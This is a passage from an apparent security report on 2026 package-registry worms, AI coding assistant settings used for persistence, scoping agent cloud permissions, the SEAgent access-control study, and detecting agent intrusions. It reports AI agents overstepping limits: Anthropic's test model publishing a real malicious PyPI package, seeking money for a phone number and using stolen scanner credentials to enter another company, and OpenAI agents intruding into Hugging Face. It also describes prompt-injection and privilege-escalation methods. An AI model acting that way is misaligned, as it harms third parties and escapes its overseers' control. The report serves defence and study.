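OpenAI reports in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) that it found the malware on two employees' devices and that the attacker took a limited number of credentials from code repositories those employees could open. The repositories also held signing certificates, which let a computer check that an app comes from OpenAI. OpenAI found no misuse of the credentials and no altered software, but it replaced the certificates as a precaution and required Mac users to update their apps.

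OpenAI had begun to roll out a setting that blocks packages until they have been public for a minimum time, but the two devices didn't have it yet. This delay reduces the number of machines that install a bad version before someone notices it.

According to Gridinsoft's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages With Signed Malware* (2026), the monitoring software company Grafana Labs replaced its credentials after the attack but missed one workflow token, which the attackers used to copy private repositories. Grafana Labs concluded in its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) that the attackers had stayed within its GitHub environment and had not reached customers' production systems.

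#### Later waves

On 12 May, TeamPCP published the worm's code, which let other attackers start their own outbreaks. A week later, a new wave poisoned 323 packages. VPNCentral's *Over 600 npm package versions hit in Mini Shai-Hulud supply chain attack* (2026) cites Snyk's finding that the compromised account maintained hundreds of packages. So one credential was enough for a large attack, even if few victims had one like it.

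The worm returned again on 4 August in a wave that affected 2,225 package versions, according to Sonatype's *Mini Shai-Hulud npm Attack* (2026). Microsoft describes what seems to be the same wave, which affected more than 400 packages from unrelated publishers.

### Miasma and the Red Hat packages

Miasma is a worm built from Mini Shai-Hulud's published code. Its first known large target was Red Hat, an enterprise software company. Tenable's *What the Miasma campaign reveals about the new supply chain threat model* traces the attack to a stolen session cookie, a small file that keeps a user signed in to a website. The cookie had been on sale for seven weeks before attackers used it.

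They apparently used it to enter a Red Hat employee's GitHub account and change the project's code and release workflow. On 1 June the workflow published malicious versions of 32 packages. Microsoft (2026) found that these versions carried genuine provenance signatures, which certify which project's build system made a package. Red Hat's build system had made them, so anyone who checked the signatures would have found nothing wrong.

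Securonix (2026) puts the packages' weekly downloads at about 80,000, while TechNadu's *Over 30 Red Hat npm Packages Compromised by Shai-Hulud Malware Variant* reports a figure of about 117,000 from the security company Aikido. According to Securonix, the worm had reached 57 more packages from other maintainers by 3 June, including one from the voice-AI company Vapi with over 408,000 monthly downloads.

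Miasma requests tokens from the metadata services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which let the attacker act as an infected cloud machine as well as steal the passwords stored on it. It also reads secrets from the memory of GitHub's build machines, which Microsoft thinks were its main target. It then searches npm for packages the victim maintains and publishes poisoned versions of them. Miasma puts much of the stolen data in a public repository under the victim's own GitHub account. Microsoft also found a decoy token, and if the victim cancels it, the worm may delete the victim's files.

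GitHub, which owns npm, responded by cancelling every npm token that could publish without a second sign-in check. That should have cut the share of victims whose machines could spread the malware, at least until maintainers created new tokens. Cancelling tokens couldn't stop an attacker who controlled a trusted release workflow, as at Red Hat. On 24 June, according to ThaiCERT's *Miasma Malware Campaign Found Hiding Malicious Code*, attackers took over another maintainer's account and updated all the packages they had targeted in less than three seconds, too fast for any maintainer to react before the last release.

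### Hiding in the settings of AI coding assistants

When a developer opens a project, an AI coding assistant reads settings in the project's folder that can make it run a program at the start of each session. The worm Mini Shai-Hulud added itself to the settings for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and for the code editor VS Code, according to an analysis by the security company Socket reported by VentureBeat. A developer who removed the poisoned package but left the settings unchanged would run the worm again the next time they opened the project.

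The worm can also spread through settings files, without a package registry. Developers usually work on copies of shared repositories, so if the worm saves its files to the shared version, colleagues download them with the rest of the code. The Next Web's *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack* (2026) reports that Miasma uses stolen tokens to copy itself into any repository the victim can change. Downloading the project and opening it in an AI coding assistant is then enough to infect another developer's machine. Removing the packages from npm doesn't remove these copies.

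Miasma skips branches (versions of the code) that the owner has protected, so a colleague who works only from a protected main branch wouldn't receive the files this way unless someone merged them.

On 9 June, an unknown person published what they claimed was the complete Miasma toolkit. Dataminr (2026) reports that the toolkit can target 15 AI coding agents.

#### The disabled Microsoft repositories

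On 5 June, GitHub disabled 73 repositories belonging to Microsoft, many of them for its cloud service Azure. In *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again*, an analysis for StepSecurity, Kurmi (2026) links this to a malicious change in one of them, durabletask. The attacker used a contributor's previously compromised account to plant settings files that would steal credentials when a developer opened the project in Claude Code, VS Code or two other tools.

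Attackers had already published three malicious versions of the durabletask package on 19 May, according to OpenSourceMalware's *Miasma Blight Reaches Microsoft*. PyPI removed them within hours. OpenSourceMalware suspects that the attackers kept some of the credentials from that incident. If so, they could have used those credentials in the second attack even though the packages were gone.

Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials* (2026) describes all 73 repositories as compromised, but the public evidence doesn't support that number. GitHub disabled them within 105 seconds, apparently through an automated process that selected repositories partly by owner, so some may have been clean. OpenSourceMalware calls the link to Miasma circumstantial, and HaystackID notes that nobody has publicly established whether the disabled repositories carried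 the malicious settings files. Microsoft told Expert Insights that it had temporarily removed some repositories while it investigated potentially malicious content, restored them all after review, and notified a small number of customers who might have downloaded something from them.

The 105 seconds measure only how long the shutdown took, and the malicious change was already there. They don't measure how quickly anyone contained the attack, as The Next Web implies.

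The shutdown itself broke build jobs at many companies, because one of the disabled repositories held a ready-made step they use to deploy software to Azure.

### The package that Anthropic's test agent published

An AI agent can also start such a chain without an attacker. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) that its model Claude Mythos 5 had released a malicious package on the real PyPI during a test.

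The model's task was to break into a fictional company's systems and find a hidden piece of text. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

Among the fictional company's files, the model found instructions telling new developers to install a Python package that didn't exist. Anyone can register an unused name on PyPI, so the model wrote a malicious package with that name, expecting the company's computers to install it. It needed an e-mail address to open a PyPI account, and it tried to get a phone number to sign up for one, even trying to obtain money to pay for the number. It eventually found an e-mail provider that didn't require a phone number.

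Early in the run, the model reasoned that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computer's calendar showed 2026. Anthropic says that going to such lengths fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever the model had concluded.

The package was public for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it. In that time it ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs PyPI packages to check them for malware. The model's code sent the scanner's credentials to a collection point. The model then used them to enter more of the company's infrastructure, although it had no prior information about the company.

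This attack went from a package to a machine, and then through that machine's credentials into another company's systems. Anthropic doesn't report that the model used the stolen credentials to publish anything else, so the attack didn't become a worm. The scanner was an unusual victim because its job is to run software that may be malicious. For the same reason, it should have held no credentials for other systems.

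The details come from Anthropic's own review of its records, and the company was still arranging an independent review by METR when it published them. Anthropic says the monitoring and filters that accompany its public models would have blocked this behaviour, but it had turned them off. It started checking 141,006 test runs only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. Anthropic had contacted two of the three organisations affected across all the incidents, and neither had noticed anything itself.

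### Why agents raise the exposure

When a developer asks a coding agent to add a feature without specifying a library, the agent may choose and install one itself. VPNCentral's *Claude-assisted commit adds PromptMink malware to crypto trading agent* (2026) describes a possible example from February 2026. A code change that listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as co-author added a harmless-looking package to an automated trading program, and that package brought in a second one that stole secrets. The security company ReversingLabs found the change. The co-author label shows that the model took part, but not whether the model or the developer chose the package.

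A developer who installs packages by hand can make the same mistake, but an agent can make it more often and without anyone watching. Wrong instructions can also mislead an agent, as Khan's issue titles did in his tests. The document in Anthropic's test named an unregistered package. If an attacker had registered that name, an agent that then followed the document would have installed the attacker's code.

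Agents also often run in environments that hold valuable credentials. Suppose the retailer had deployed its sales agent on the morning of 24 March, with a framework that used an unpinned copy of LiteLLM. The malicious code could then have run with the agent's permissions. Under Google's default account or the role from Amazon's starter toolkit, those permissions covered far more than the sales figures. The missing version number would have been the only mistake in the retailer's own code.

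There is less evidence of infected agents than of infected developers. Microsoft thinks Miasma was aimed mainly at build servers, and the published analyses of these outbreaks don't list cloud-hosted agents among the victims. But Miasma's requests to metadata services would also work in many agents' runtimes, so the same code could steal an agent's token.

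## Limiting what one agent can reach

Malicious code that gets into an agent's runtime, whether through a poisoned package or a crafted issue title, can use every permission the agent has. A company can work out in advance what an attacker could reach with those permissions, and remove the ones that give the most access.

### Calculating reach

This formula gives an agent's reach, both direct and through other identities:

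reach(a) = direct(a) ∪ reach(b), for every identity b that a can use

Here a is the agent's identity, and direct(a) is the list of things its own permissions give it access to. The sign ∪ merges lists and removes duplicates. One identity can use another by calling it, sending it code to run, issuing tokens in its name or changing a file that it loads. If two agents can call each other, the formula is circular, so the calculation adds each identity only once and stops when there is nothing new to add.

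The numbers in this example are invented. The retailer runs the sales agent and 11 other agents in one AWS account, which also has 12 memory stores (one for each agent), 25 image repositories and 6 code interpreters. The sales agent starts with a role full of wildcards, like the one the AgentCore starter toolkit wrote. A developer then replaces it with a scoped role that gives access only to the sales agent's own memory store, image repository and interpreter.

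Later, the sales team wants to correct prices in the online shop without waiting for a programmer. The developer lets the sales agent call a release agent, which builds the shop's price program and saves it as a container image. Four of the shop's services pull that image when they start.

| | Wildcard role, direct reach only | Scoped role | Scoped role that can call the release agent |
|---|---|---|---|
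| Memory stores | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| Image repositories | 25 | 1 | 3 |
| Code interpreters | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Other agents | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Services that run the released image | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 54 | 3 | at most 12 |

The single new permission adds nine things: the release agent, its memory, its own image, its interpreter, the repository it writes to, and the four services. The wildcard role can also call the release agent, so adding the four services raises its total from 54 to 58, not counting what the other ten agents' tools can open.

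Twelve is an upper bound, reached only if every link works for the attacker. An attacker who controls the sales agent can only send the release agent a request. The release agent's model may refuse it, and the agent's tools may not be able to read its memory or copy its image. If the release agent builds only from code that a person has approved, the attacker can start a release but can't choose what goes into it. The four services also won't run a new image until they next pull one.

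The figure is an upper bound only if the list of links is complete. A list based on the permissions of the agent's token would have omitted Cline's build cache. A password left in an image or a support case is also a link, and no list of roles contains it. The figure also counts everything equally, although the repository that feeds the shop matters more than a dozen old test images. It works best for comparing two versions of one agent's role.

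### One identity for each agent

Giving each agent its own identity stops an attacker who compromises one agent from using permissions granted for another. It doesn't protect whatever the agent needs for its own job, so an attacker who controls the sales agent can still copy the sales figures. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all offer identities for individual agents, but each company restricts different things.

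#### Google

Google's agent identity starts with narrow roles and no storage access. Google Cloud's *Agent Identity overview* adds that nobody can impersonate such an identity (issue tokens in its name) and developers can't create long-lived keys for it. Both restrictions remove links from the formula, but the right to update the agent's code is still a link, because the new code runs under the agent's identity.

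Customers can add a principal access boundary, which limits the resources an identity can use, whatever roles it holds. If the retailer confines its agents to one group of projects, mistakenly giving the sales agent a company-wide role won't extend its access beyond that group.

Deleting an agent doesn't delete its grants, which stay in the customer's policies until someone removes them. A replacement with the same name and code gets a new identity and inherits none of those grants. This is safe, but a developer has to grant the replacement its access again.

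#### Amazon

AWS publishes a second sample AgentCore execution role alongside the one that covers every image repository. The second is for agents that a developer uploads directly as code, and it has no image permissions, so a compromised agent deployed this way with the sample role can't use it to reach image repositories.

AgentCore also gives agents a workload identity, which they use to get credentials for outside services. AWS's *Scope down access to credential providers by workload identity* explains that customers can limit which stored credentials each agent can fetch. The retailer could let the sales agent fetch only the Salesforce credential.

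The sample role for container agents limits each agent to workload identities that carry its own name. But it lets the agent request a token for a user by supplying that user's identifier, and AgentCore doesn't check the identifier with the company's sign-in service. An attacker who controls the sales agent could supply the finance director's identifier and might then get the director's credentials for outside services, which AgentCore stores. AWS recommends explicitly denying this permission in production if the application has verified sign-in tokens, so a customer who copies the sample has to remove the permission.

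#### Microsoft

Microsoft Entra limits agents mainly by listing the access they can't have. Microsoft bars them from Global Administrator, User Administrator and many other powerful roles, and from any role a customer has created. Microsoft says agents can hold only lower-privileged roles, such as a reader role, but its list of more than 80 permitted roles includes Exchange Administrator, SharePoint Administrator and Teams Administrator.

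Compass Security tried to give an agent 1,041 permissions across 79 resources. Microsoft blocked 97 and allowed 944. Many of the allowed permissions may be harmless, but Compass Security classes six as dangerous. One of these lets its holder assign roles, and at the time of the test an agent could use it to assign the Global Administrator role, which Microsoft doesn't let agents hold. The tester took over the account of a blueprint's owner, added a credential to the blueprint, signed in as an agent made from it, and used the agent's permission to make the owner's account a Global Administrator.

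In Compass Security's tests, people with the AI Administrator role could add credentials to blueprints, and Microsoft lists that role among those agents can hold. If the role works the same way for agents, an attacker who controlled an agent with that role could also sign in as agents made from other blueprints.

Compass Security found no limits on which Azure roles, including Owner, an agent can hold. It also found that an agent's own entry doesn't show the permissions the agent inherits from its blueprint. An administrator who checks only that entry would therefore leave items out of direct(a).

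### Access to the token and the network

Even a narrow identity is useful to an attacker who gets its token. AWS's *RuntimeMetadataConfiguration* describes a setting that makes an agent's runtime accept only version 2 requests to the metadata service. On Amazon's ordinary virtual machines, version 2 requires the caller to get a session token first, which an attacker can't do through most request-forgery flaws. The setting should therefore stop an attacker who can only make the agent fetch an address.

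It doesn't stop an attacker who can run code there. According to AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, this is true in every network mode, and the same risk applies to code interpreters and AgentCore's browser tool.

AWS advises customers to allow only the outbound network traffic an agent needs, and administrators can require every agent to run in an approved network. With these limits, an attacker in the sales agent's runtime can't open a remote-control connection to their own server or send files there.

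An attacker can still send data out through an allowed service. If the rules permit all traffic to Amazon's storage service, an attacker could copy the sales files to a bucket in their own AWS account. AWS therefore suggests letting the private storage connection reach only named buckets.

An agent can also leak data through its replies. Unit 42's test agent returned its token in an ordinary answer, which outbound rules wouldn't have blocked. With Google's agent identity, the copied token wouldn't have worked outside the runtime.

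### Short-lived credentials

Credentials that expire quickly mainly protect against someone using an old copy, such as a key left in a forgotten log. They help less against an attacker as fast as Torkura's test agent or OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face.

An agent can also use narrower credentials for each task. Moses points out that an agent on AgentCore can ask Amazon for temporary credentials for another role. The sales agent's execution role might be able to do little except switch to a role that reads sales figures or one that updates customer records. If the temporary credentials for reading sales figures leaked, the thief couldn't use them to change customer records. But code running in the runtime can request each role in turn, so the agent can still reach everything those roles can open.

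Keeping a credential out of the runtime protects it better. When customers use agent identity with Google's Agent Gateway and its Gemini Enterprise application, Google Cloud encrypts users' credentials for connected services and decrypts them only at the gateway. An attacker in the runtime can still send requests through the gateway while they control the agent, but can't steal a user's Jira or Salesforce token and use it later.

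### Separate memory and interpreters

In the invented account, the scoped role means the sales agent can no longer directly reach 11 memory stores and 5 interpreters. Torkura also advises keeping the memory store's identifier out of the container image and supplying it when the agent starts. This adds a useful barrier but doesn't replace the permission check, because an identifier isn't a password and may appear in logs or settings.

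Separate memory stops one agent from planting instructions in another's, but a hostile e-mail can still lead the sales agent to write a false note in its own memory. To guard against this, Torkura recommends limiting who may write to a memory store and checking where content came from before AgentCore turns it into a lasting record. Pasquini and colleagues knew of no automatic way to check where content came from reliably.

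An interpreter also needs its own narrow role, which under AWS's rule should have no more access than the interpreter's callers. If the sales agent's interpreter can open only the sales bucket, an attacker who sends it code gains no new access.

Granting roles to all agents at once for convenience can undo this separation. Google Cloud suggests granting a set of basic roles to all agents in a project, including one it describes as giving access to "running inference, sessions, and memory". That description doesn't limit the role to an agent's own memory. Before granting it across a project, an administrator should check whether it would let the sales agent read the staff agent's conversations.

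### Permission for one agent to call another

A scoped role limits only the agent that holds it, so the release agent's owner also needs a policy on the release agent that denies every caller except a few named roles. AWS checks the policies on both an agent's runtime and its endpoint, the address that callers use.

Owners can name roles this way only if the agent accepts AWS identities. If it accepts sign-in tokens from outside, AWS requires the policy's statements to cover every caller, so the owner has to restrict access by other conditions, such as the network a request comes from.

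Companies can also make agents call each other through a gateway, a checkpoint that applies rules to each request. AWS warns that callers who can reach an agent directly bypass these rules, so the owner has to make the agent refuse any call that doesn't come through the gateway. Google Cloud says its similar product, Agent Gateway, enforces access policies when agents call tools and other destinations.

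None of these checks tests whether a particular request makes sense. If the sales agent has permission to call the release agent, an attacker's price change passes as easily as a real one. Having a person approve each request would be practical for price changes if the sales team makes only a few a week, but not for a stock check that happens hundreds of times a day. The approver also has to see the actual change to the price program, because the attacker may have written the description that comes with it.

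### Checks between the model and its tools

Cloud permissions apply to an agent's identity, regardless of what led the model to make a request. A control between the model and its tools can take into account what the model has just read. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a control of this kind called SEAgent, which uses mandatory access control. Under this method, the system applies the same rules to every program, and the programs can't change them.

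For each request, SEAgent records which user made it, which agents passed messages and which tools returned data. Each tool has labels for what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the action is, whether the tool's output is trustworthy and whether that output is personal. When the model tries to call a tool, SEAgent checks this record and the tool's labels against its rules. Depending on the rule, SEAgent allows the call, blocks it or asks the user.

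Ji and colleagues wrote four rules for their tests. One blocks tools that write or execute something of moderate or high sensitivity if unverified outside content appears earlier on the path. The other three cover sensitive personal data sent to an e-mail tool, unverified documents from a database, and agents from unverified sources.

Suppose a customer's e-mail contains hidden text telling the sales agent to have the ordering agent buy 500 umbrellas. The path runs from the e-mail through both agents to the purchasing tool, so the first rule blocks the purchase. The rule doesn't depend on spotting the hidden text, so clever wording doesn't get around it. But it would also block a purchase prompted by an honest customer's e-mail.

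#### What the tests found

In AgentDojo, a test that simulates banking, travel, messaging and office work, attacks succeeded against an undefended agent 39.14% of the time and never against SEAgent. SEAgent also blocked every attack in InjecAgent, another widely used test.

The rules did this without making the model harder to fool. In the InjecAgent tests where poisoned documents told the agent to cause physical harm, the undefended agent obeyed in 80% of cases. With SEAgent in place, a rule had to intervene about as often, in 79% of cases.

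Ji and colleagues used a different test, API-Bank, to measure how often SEAgent's tool calls were correct in ordinary work.

| Tools the task needed | Undefended agent | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|
| One | 75.82% | 77.78% |
| Two | 74.39% | 50.00% |
| Three or more | 66.67% | 77.78% |
| All tasks | 72.97% | 68.29% |

The drop on two-tool tasks is large, although Ji and colleagues call the overall difference modest. The rules were probably not the main cause. In another version of the test, with SEAgent's memory component switched off, the rules blocked no legitimate two-tool tasks and the drop was much smaller, from 79.27% to 71.34%. The memory component, which selects what the agent remembers from earlier exchanges, may explain much of the rest of the drop.

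In that version the rules produced two false alarms, both when the agent had read Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling the Wikipedia tool as trusted. That would prevent the false alarms but also let hostile edits through, since anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles. The researchers tested attacks and ordinary work on different sets of tasks, so the figures don't measure how much useful work the rules would block in the banking and office tasks where they stopped attacks.

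There is less evidence for systems of several agents. Ji and colleagues tested the confused deputy problem with a case study, in which a malicious browser agent asked a smart-lock agent to open the front door and SEAgent blocked the request. Several agents also worked well together in their tests, but with rule enforcement turned off, so those results don't show that the agents would do about as well with the rules enforced.

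#### What SEAgent assumes

SEAgent assumes that its tools are trustworthy, but an MCP server can be malicious. It also assumes that agents exceed their task only when hostile input prompts them, but in Yang and colleagues' tests, models chose administrator tools after a connection error. Finally, it assumes that the attacker can't interfere with the running program, but an attacker with code in the runtime can use the agent's token without requesting a tool.

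SEAgent also allows any action that no rule covers, so a tool with the wrong label can pass unnoticed. In the tests, a language model assigned the labels and people corrected them. A company would have to repeat that work whenever it added a tool.

This kind of control is therefore suited to stopping an attacker who can only influence the model, while cloud permissions also limit one who can run code. If the sales agent had both, SEAgent's rules would be the first defence against a hostile e-mail, and the scoped role would still limit an attacker who got past them.

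### Release jobs

An attacker who reaches a release job can affect people outside the company, so a release job should load nothing that a less trusted job can change. Cline's release job shared a build cache with a less trusted job. A release job can instead download its libraries again or keep a cache that no other job can write to. Builds then take longer, but an attacker who controls an agent that reads strangers' issues can't place files in the next release.

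A release job should also hold no standing publishing token. Trusted publishing removes the need for one, as long as the project switches off its older tokens. Test versions need their own package names and accounts.

These limits don't help if malicious code runs inside the trusted job, as it did at TanStack, or if someone changes the release workflow, as at Red Hat. Requiring a second person to approve workflow changes would help if an attacker has stolen only one account. Hugging Face's rule on what its build system may execute stopped OpenAI's agents at a similar point.

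The systems that use the software can also break the attack path. In the invented account, the four shop services could pull the price program by its digest instead of taking the newest version. The release agent could still save a bad image, but the services would ignore it until someone changed the digest in their settings. The sales agent's reach would fall from 12 to 8. The retailer would have to update the digest for every price correction, and whoever does so should review what changed.

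### What official guidance requires

CISA (2026) published *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services* on 1 May with the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The announcement lists privilege escalation among the risks of AI agents.

According to TechInformed, the agencies recommend trusted registries for outside components, a list of approved tools, and a software bill of materials, which is an inventory of everything a program contains. An approved list should keep a developer from connecting the sales agent to a copied MCP server with malicious code in it. On the day of the LiteLLM attack, the retailer could have used the inventory to find which of its agents included the package, though an inventory doesn't block anything.

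The US standards body NIST is writing control overlays for AI systems. Its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of security controls, adapted from NIST's general baselines for a particular use. The list of proposed uses includes single agents and systems of several agents but does not itself set any requirements.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, includes tool misuse, supply chain weaknesses and unexpected code execution in its 2026 top ten for applications built on agents. AWS matches these risks to its products, among them a scanner for container images and a service that signs code. Signing protects against someone swapping an image after the build, but it wouldn't have exposed the malicious Red Hat packages, because their signatures were genuine.

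### The cost of narrow permissions

Broad default permissions persist partly because they let an agent work on the first attempt. AWS writes that no single least-privilege policy fits every project its deployment tool can create, and Google Cloud recommends shared grants for common permissions "to simplify deployments". A narrow role takes more planning. On AgentCore, for example, the developer has to choose the agent's name before writing a role that refers to it.

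Narrow rules are also easy to get wrong. Google Cloud publishes a sample rule that is supposed to stop agents from creating or deleting storage buckets, but it lists the permissions for deleting buckets and creating roles. A customer who copied it would still let agents create buckets. Developers who keep getting error messages may give up and attach a full-access policy.

Much of the work of narrowing an agent's role requires no guesswork, because a deployment tool can write the names of the memory store and image repository it has just created into the role. A narrow starting point can also work with Google's agent identity, because developers can create the identity before they deploy any code and have the right grants in place for the first run. Google advises sharing common permissions but granting access to data agent by agent, which keeps most of the convenience, provided that the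 shared roles contain nothing sensitive.

Broad roles also become more dangerous without anyone editing them. If the retailer adds a thirteenth agent with its own memory store and image repository, the wildcard role's direct reach rises from 54 resources to 57, while the scoped role's stays at 3. The added risk falls on the new agent's owner, not on the developer who saved an afternoon by using the wildcard.

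The argument that narrow permissions take too much work is stronger for calls between agents, which a deployment tool can't predict. But naming the release agent in the sales agent's role takes a few minutes and gives the developer a reason to check what the release agent can change before connecting the two.

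## Detecting the movement and cutting it off

An attacker can take over even an agent with narrow permissions, so its owner also has to detect the attack and stop it. The attack is hard to detect because the attacker's requests carry the agent's real credentials. The storage service answers them as it would the agent's own, and any log entries appear under the agent's name.

The retailer's sales agent also reads different files every day as staff questions change, so an unfamiliar file in the log isn't a reliable sign of theft.

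A broad role makes an intruder even harder to detect. Refused requests are among the easiest signs to find, and a role that allows whatever the intruder tries produces none. Under the scoped role, AWS would refuse a request to list the account's other agents and log the refusal.

### What Amazon's log shows

AWS's CloudTrail service records requests as two kinds of events. Management events are operations that set up or inspect resources, such as attaching permissions to a role. Data events are operations on what the resources contain, such as reading a stored file. According to AWS's *Logging management events*, CloudTrail logs management events by default but not data events, which cost extra.

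The theft of a token can be detected when someone uses it from an address where the agent doesn't run. Elastic, which sells tools for detecting attacks, has a rule that raises an alert when the same AWS token is used from several addresses. But this works only if CloudTrail records the thief's requests. By default, it doesn't record data events, such as reading a file from AWS's storage service, so a thief who uses the token only to copy the sales files leaves no entry in the log.

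Attackers can also spread their requests across several addresses. In May 2026, Sysdig observed an intruder who broke in through a flaw in Marimo, a program for writing and running code, and then used an AI agent to go further. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* reports that the intruder used 11 addresses to send requests with stolen cloud credentials, so no single address had to send many. A rule that counts the addresses using each credential could still catch this, but not an attacker who sends requests from inside the agent's own runtime.

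Listing resources is easier to see. In Mitigant's test on AgentCore, CloudTrail recorded requests to list the account's memory stores and agents, then the download of the victim agent's image. A sales agent normally has no reason to list the company's other agents, so this sequence is probably the best clue in a default log. But someone has to write a rule to detect it, because administrators and deployment tools make the same requests legitimately.

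The log showed much less of what came next. Torkura reports that, by default, CloudTrail doesn't record data events, which include copying another agent's memory, planting a false memory entry, running code interpreter sessions, and calling another agent.

When Mitigant turned on data events, the attack accounted for only a small fraction of the log entries, and most of the others were routine memory requests. CloudTrail had also replaced the text of the planted instruction with a notice saying it was hidden for security reasons. The retailer could therefore prove that the sales agent had written to the ordering agent's memory, but would have to open the memory store to find out what it wrote.

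AWS's *Understanding Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway CloudTrail events* confirms that CloudTrail hides the contents of requests and responses in data events for AgentCore's gateway too. This is sensible because a log of everything that staff and customers type would be worth stealing. LiteLLM's company believes an attacker took engineers' tokens from its gateway's logs.

Cost also discourages logging. AWS's *Enable CloudTrail data event logging for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway resources* warns that a busy gateway can quickly generate thousands of entries, and advises customers to consider how long they leave logging on. If the retailer turns logging off after a week of testing, it will have no record of calls through the gateway during an intrusion a month later.

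A public package registry lists every new version, but the listing alone may not show whether the project's own release job published it. Cline's version 2.3.0, for example, went straight to npm and had no matching release run. Maintainers could have a program compare the registry's list with the project's release runs and alert them to any version without a match. This check would not have exposed the poisoned Red Hat packages, because the company's own workflow published them.

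| Step | Where it appears | Recorded by default? | What the record omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a stolen token elsewhere | CloudTrail | Only for management events | Whether the sender was the agent or a thief |
| Listing agents and memory stores | CloudTrail management events | Yes | The reason for the request |
| Reading stored files | CloudTrail data events | No | What the thief did with the copy |
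| Reading or changing agent memory | CloudTrail data events | No | The text |
| Sending code to an interpreter or a prompt to an agent | CloudTrail data events | No | The code or the prompt |
| Publishing a package | The registry's list of versions | Yes | Whether a maintainer approved it |

### Google's detectors for agents

Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* describes a service that monitors agents on Agent Runtime for some of these steps and reports suspected attacks in Security Command Center, Google's security monitoring product. Its runtime detectors watch programs running in the agent's environment for signs such as a remote-control connection or a search for private keys, and its log-based detectors check logs of what the agent does in the cloud. The log-based detectors are on by default, but administrators configure the runtime detectors separately, according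 to Google Cloud's *Use Agent Platform Threat Detection*. Google still labels both kinds as previews.

| What the agent does | Google's default severity |
|---|---|
| Gets a token from the metadata service | Low |
| Looks up its own account's permissions | Low if allowed, high if refused |
| Issues a token for another account | Low |
| Repeatedly tries to make changes and is refused | Medium |
| Copies BigQuery data to a table outside the organisation | High |
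| Exports BigQuery data to a storage bucket outside the organisation | Low, or medium if the data is sensitive |

The low rating for getting a token makes sense, because Google's own libraries request tokens in the background. But an administrator who reads only high-severity findings would miss the first step of Unit 42's attack. The second step might not produce a finding, since none of the listed agent detectors covers an agent that reads every storage bucket in its own project. The last two rows are odd, because a thief gets the data either way.

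A detector that reads a log also finds nothing if the customer doesn't keep that log. Several of these detectors depend on data access logs, so the retailer should check that its project records them.

The runtime detectors can take up to a minute to start monitoring. An attack as fast as Mitigant's could therefore finish undetected if it began when the agent started. Google also discards the data the detectors collect unless they identify an incident, so investigators can't review it later.

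Google Cloud's more general detectors for AI services look for signs such as a dormant account becoming active or requests from a new part of the world.

### How Hugging Face noticed its intruders

Hugging Face says it detected the intrusion by OpenAI's agents when its systems correlated signals that were weak on their own. These systems collect security data and use a language model to separate likely attacks from everyday noise.

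According to noze, Hugging Face acknowledges in its later timeline that several layers of its security produced alerts during the attack, but that nothing raised their severity as it should have, so they weren't connected in time. This is compatible with the earlier account if the signals were connected only near the end. The agents gained root on a machine on the evening of Saturday 11 July, and their last recorded action was about 42 hours later, after the security team had cut their network access. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

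To understand the attack, Hugging Face recovered the agents' logs from a machine outside its network that they had used as a base, and matched them with its platform's records, according to the summary quoted by Schneier on Security. The agents had split up and encrypted much of what they sent. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators recovered after working out the encryption key, noze reports.

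Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, which refused because the logs were full of real attack commands. noze names the models as Claude Opus and Fable. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. It says the analysis took hours instead of days and the stolen credentials in the logs never left its systems. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it, though it isn't arguing against safeguards on commercial models.

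#### Mapping the attack to detection rules

Elastic later matched public accounts of the intrusion to its detection rules. Some rules flag a data-processing program on the worker that opens a command line or downloads a file. Others cover later steps, including requesting a Kubernetes token, creating a privileged pod and reading several different secrets in quick succession. One more rule flags the first time an identity looks up which AWS account it is using, which intruders often do with a stolen key.

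Elastic advises companies to watch for such outcomes even when an approved agent causes them. Exempting the sales agent would prevent many false alarms, but it would also exempt a thief who controls that agent.

AI intruders also leave some unusual traces. The agents in the Hugging Face case repeated actions that had already succeeded and followed skilled commands with malformed ones. Fortune reported that most of their attempts failed. Elastic recommends using such behaviour as supporting evidence, not as sufficient reason to block something.

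Elastic wrote its analysis after the facts were public, and replayed the attack through its product with invented data. This is good evidence that the attack's steps leave visible traces, but weaker evidence that a security team would have noticed them among a normal day's alerts. Elastic doesn't claim to cover everything the agents tried.

### How much time defenders have

Mitigant's attack on its own test agents took less than a minute. No person could have read an alert and responded in that time.

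Real intrusions have taken longer. Clark's *AI agent at the wheel*, written for Sysdig, which sells threat detection, describes an intruder who went from the flaw in Marimo to a copy of an internal database within an hour.

*Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a longer case reported by the Israeli security company Sygnia. A lone attacker who wanted to extort money got an AWS access key through a weakness in an internet-facing application. With the help of AI, the attacker then simultaneously searched for more credentials, created ways to get back in, copied databases, and disrupted services to show the victim what they could do. Sygnia says the attack took 72 hours and would have taken weeks without AI.

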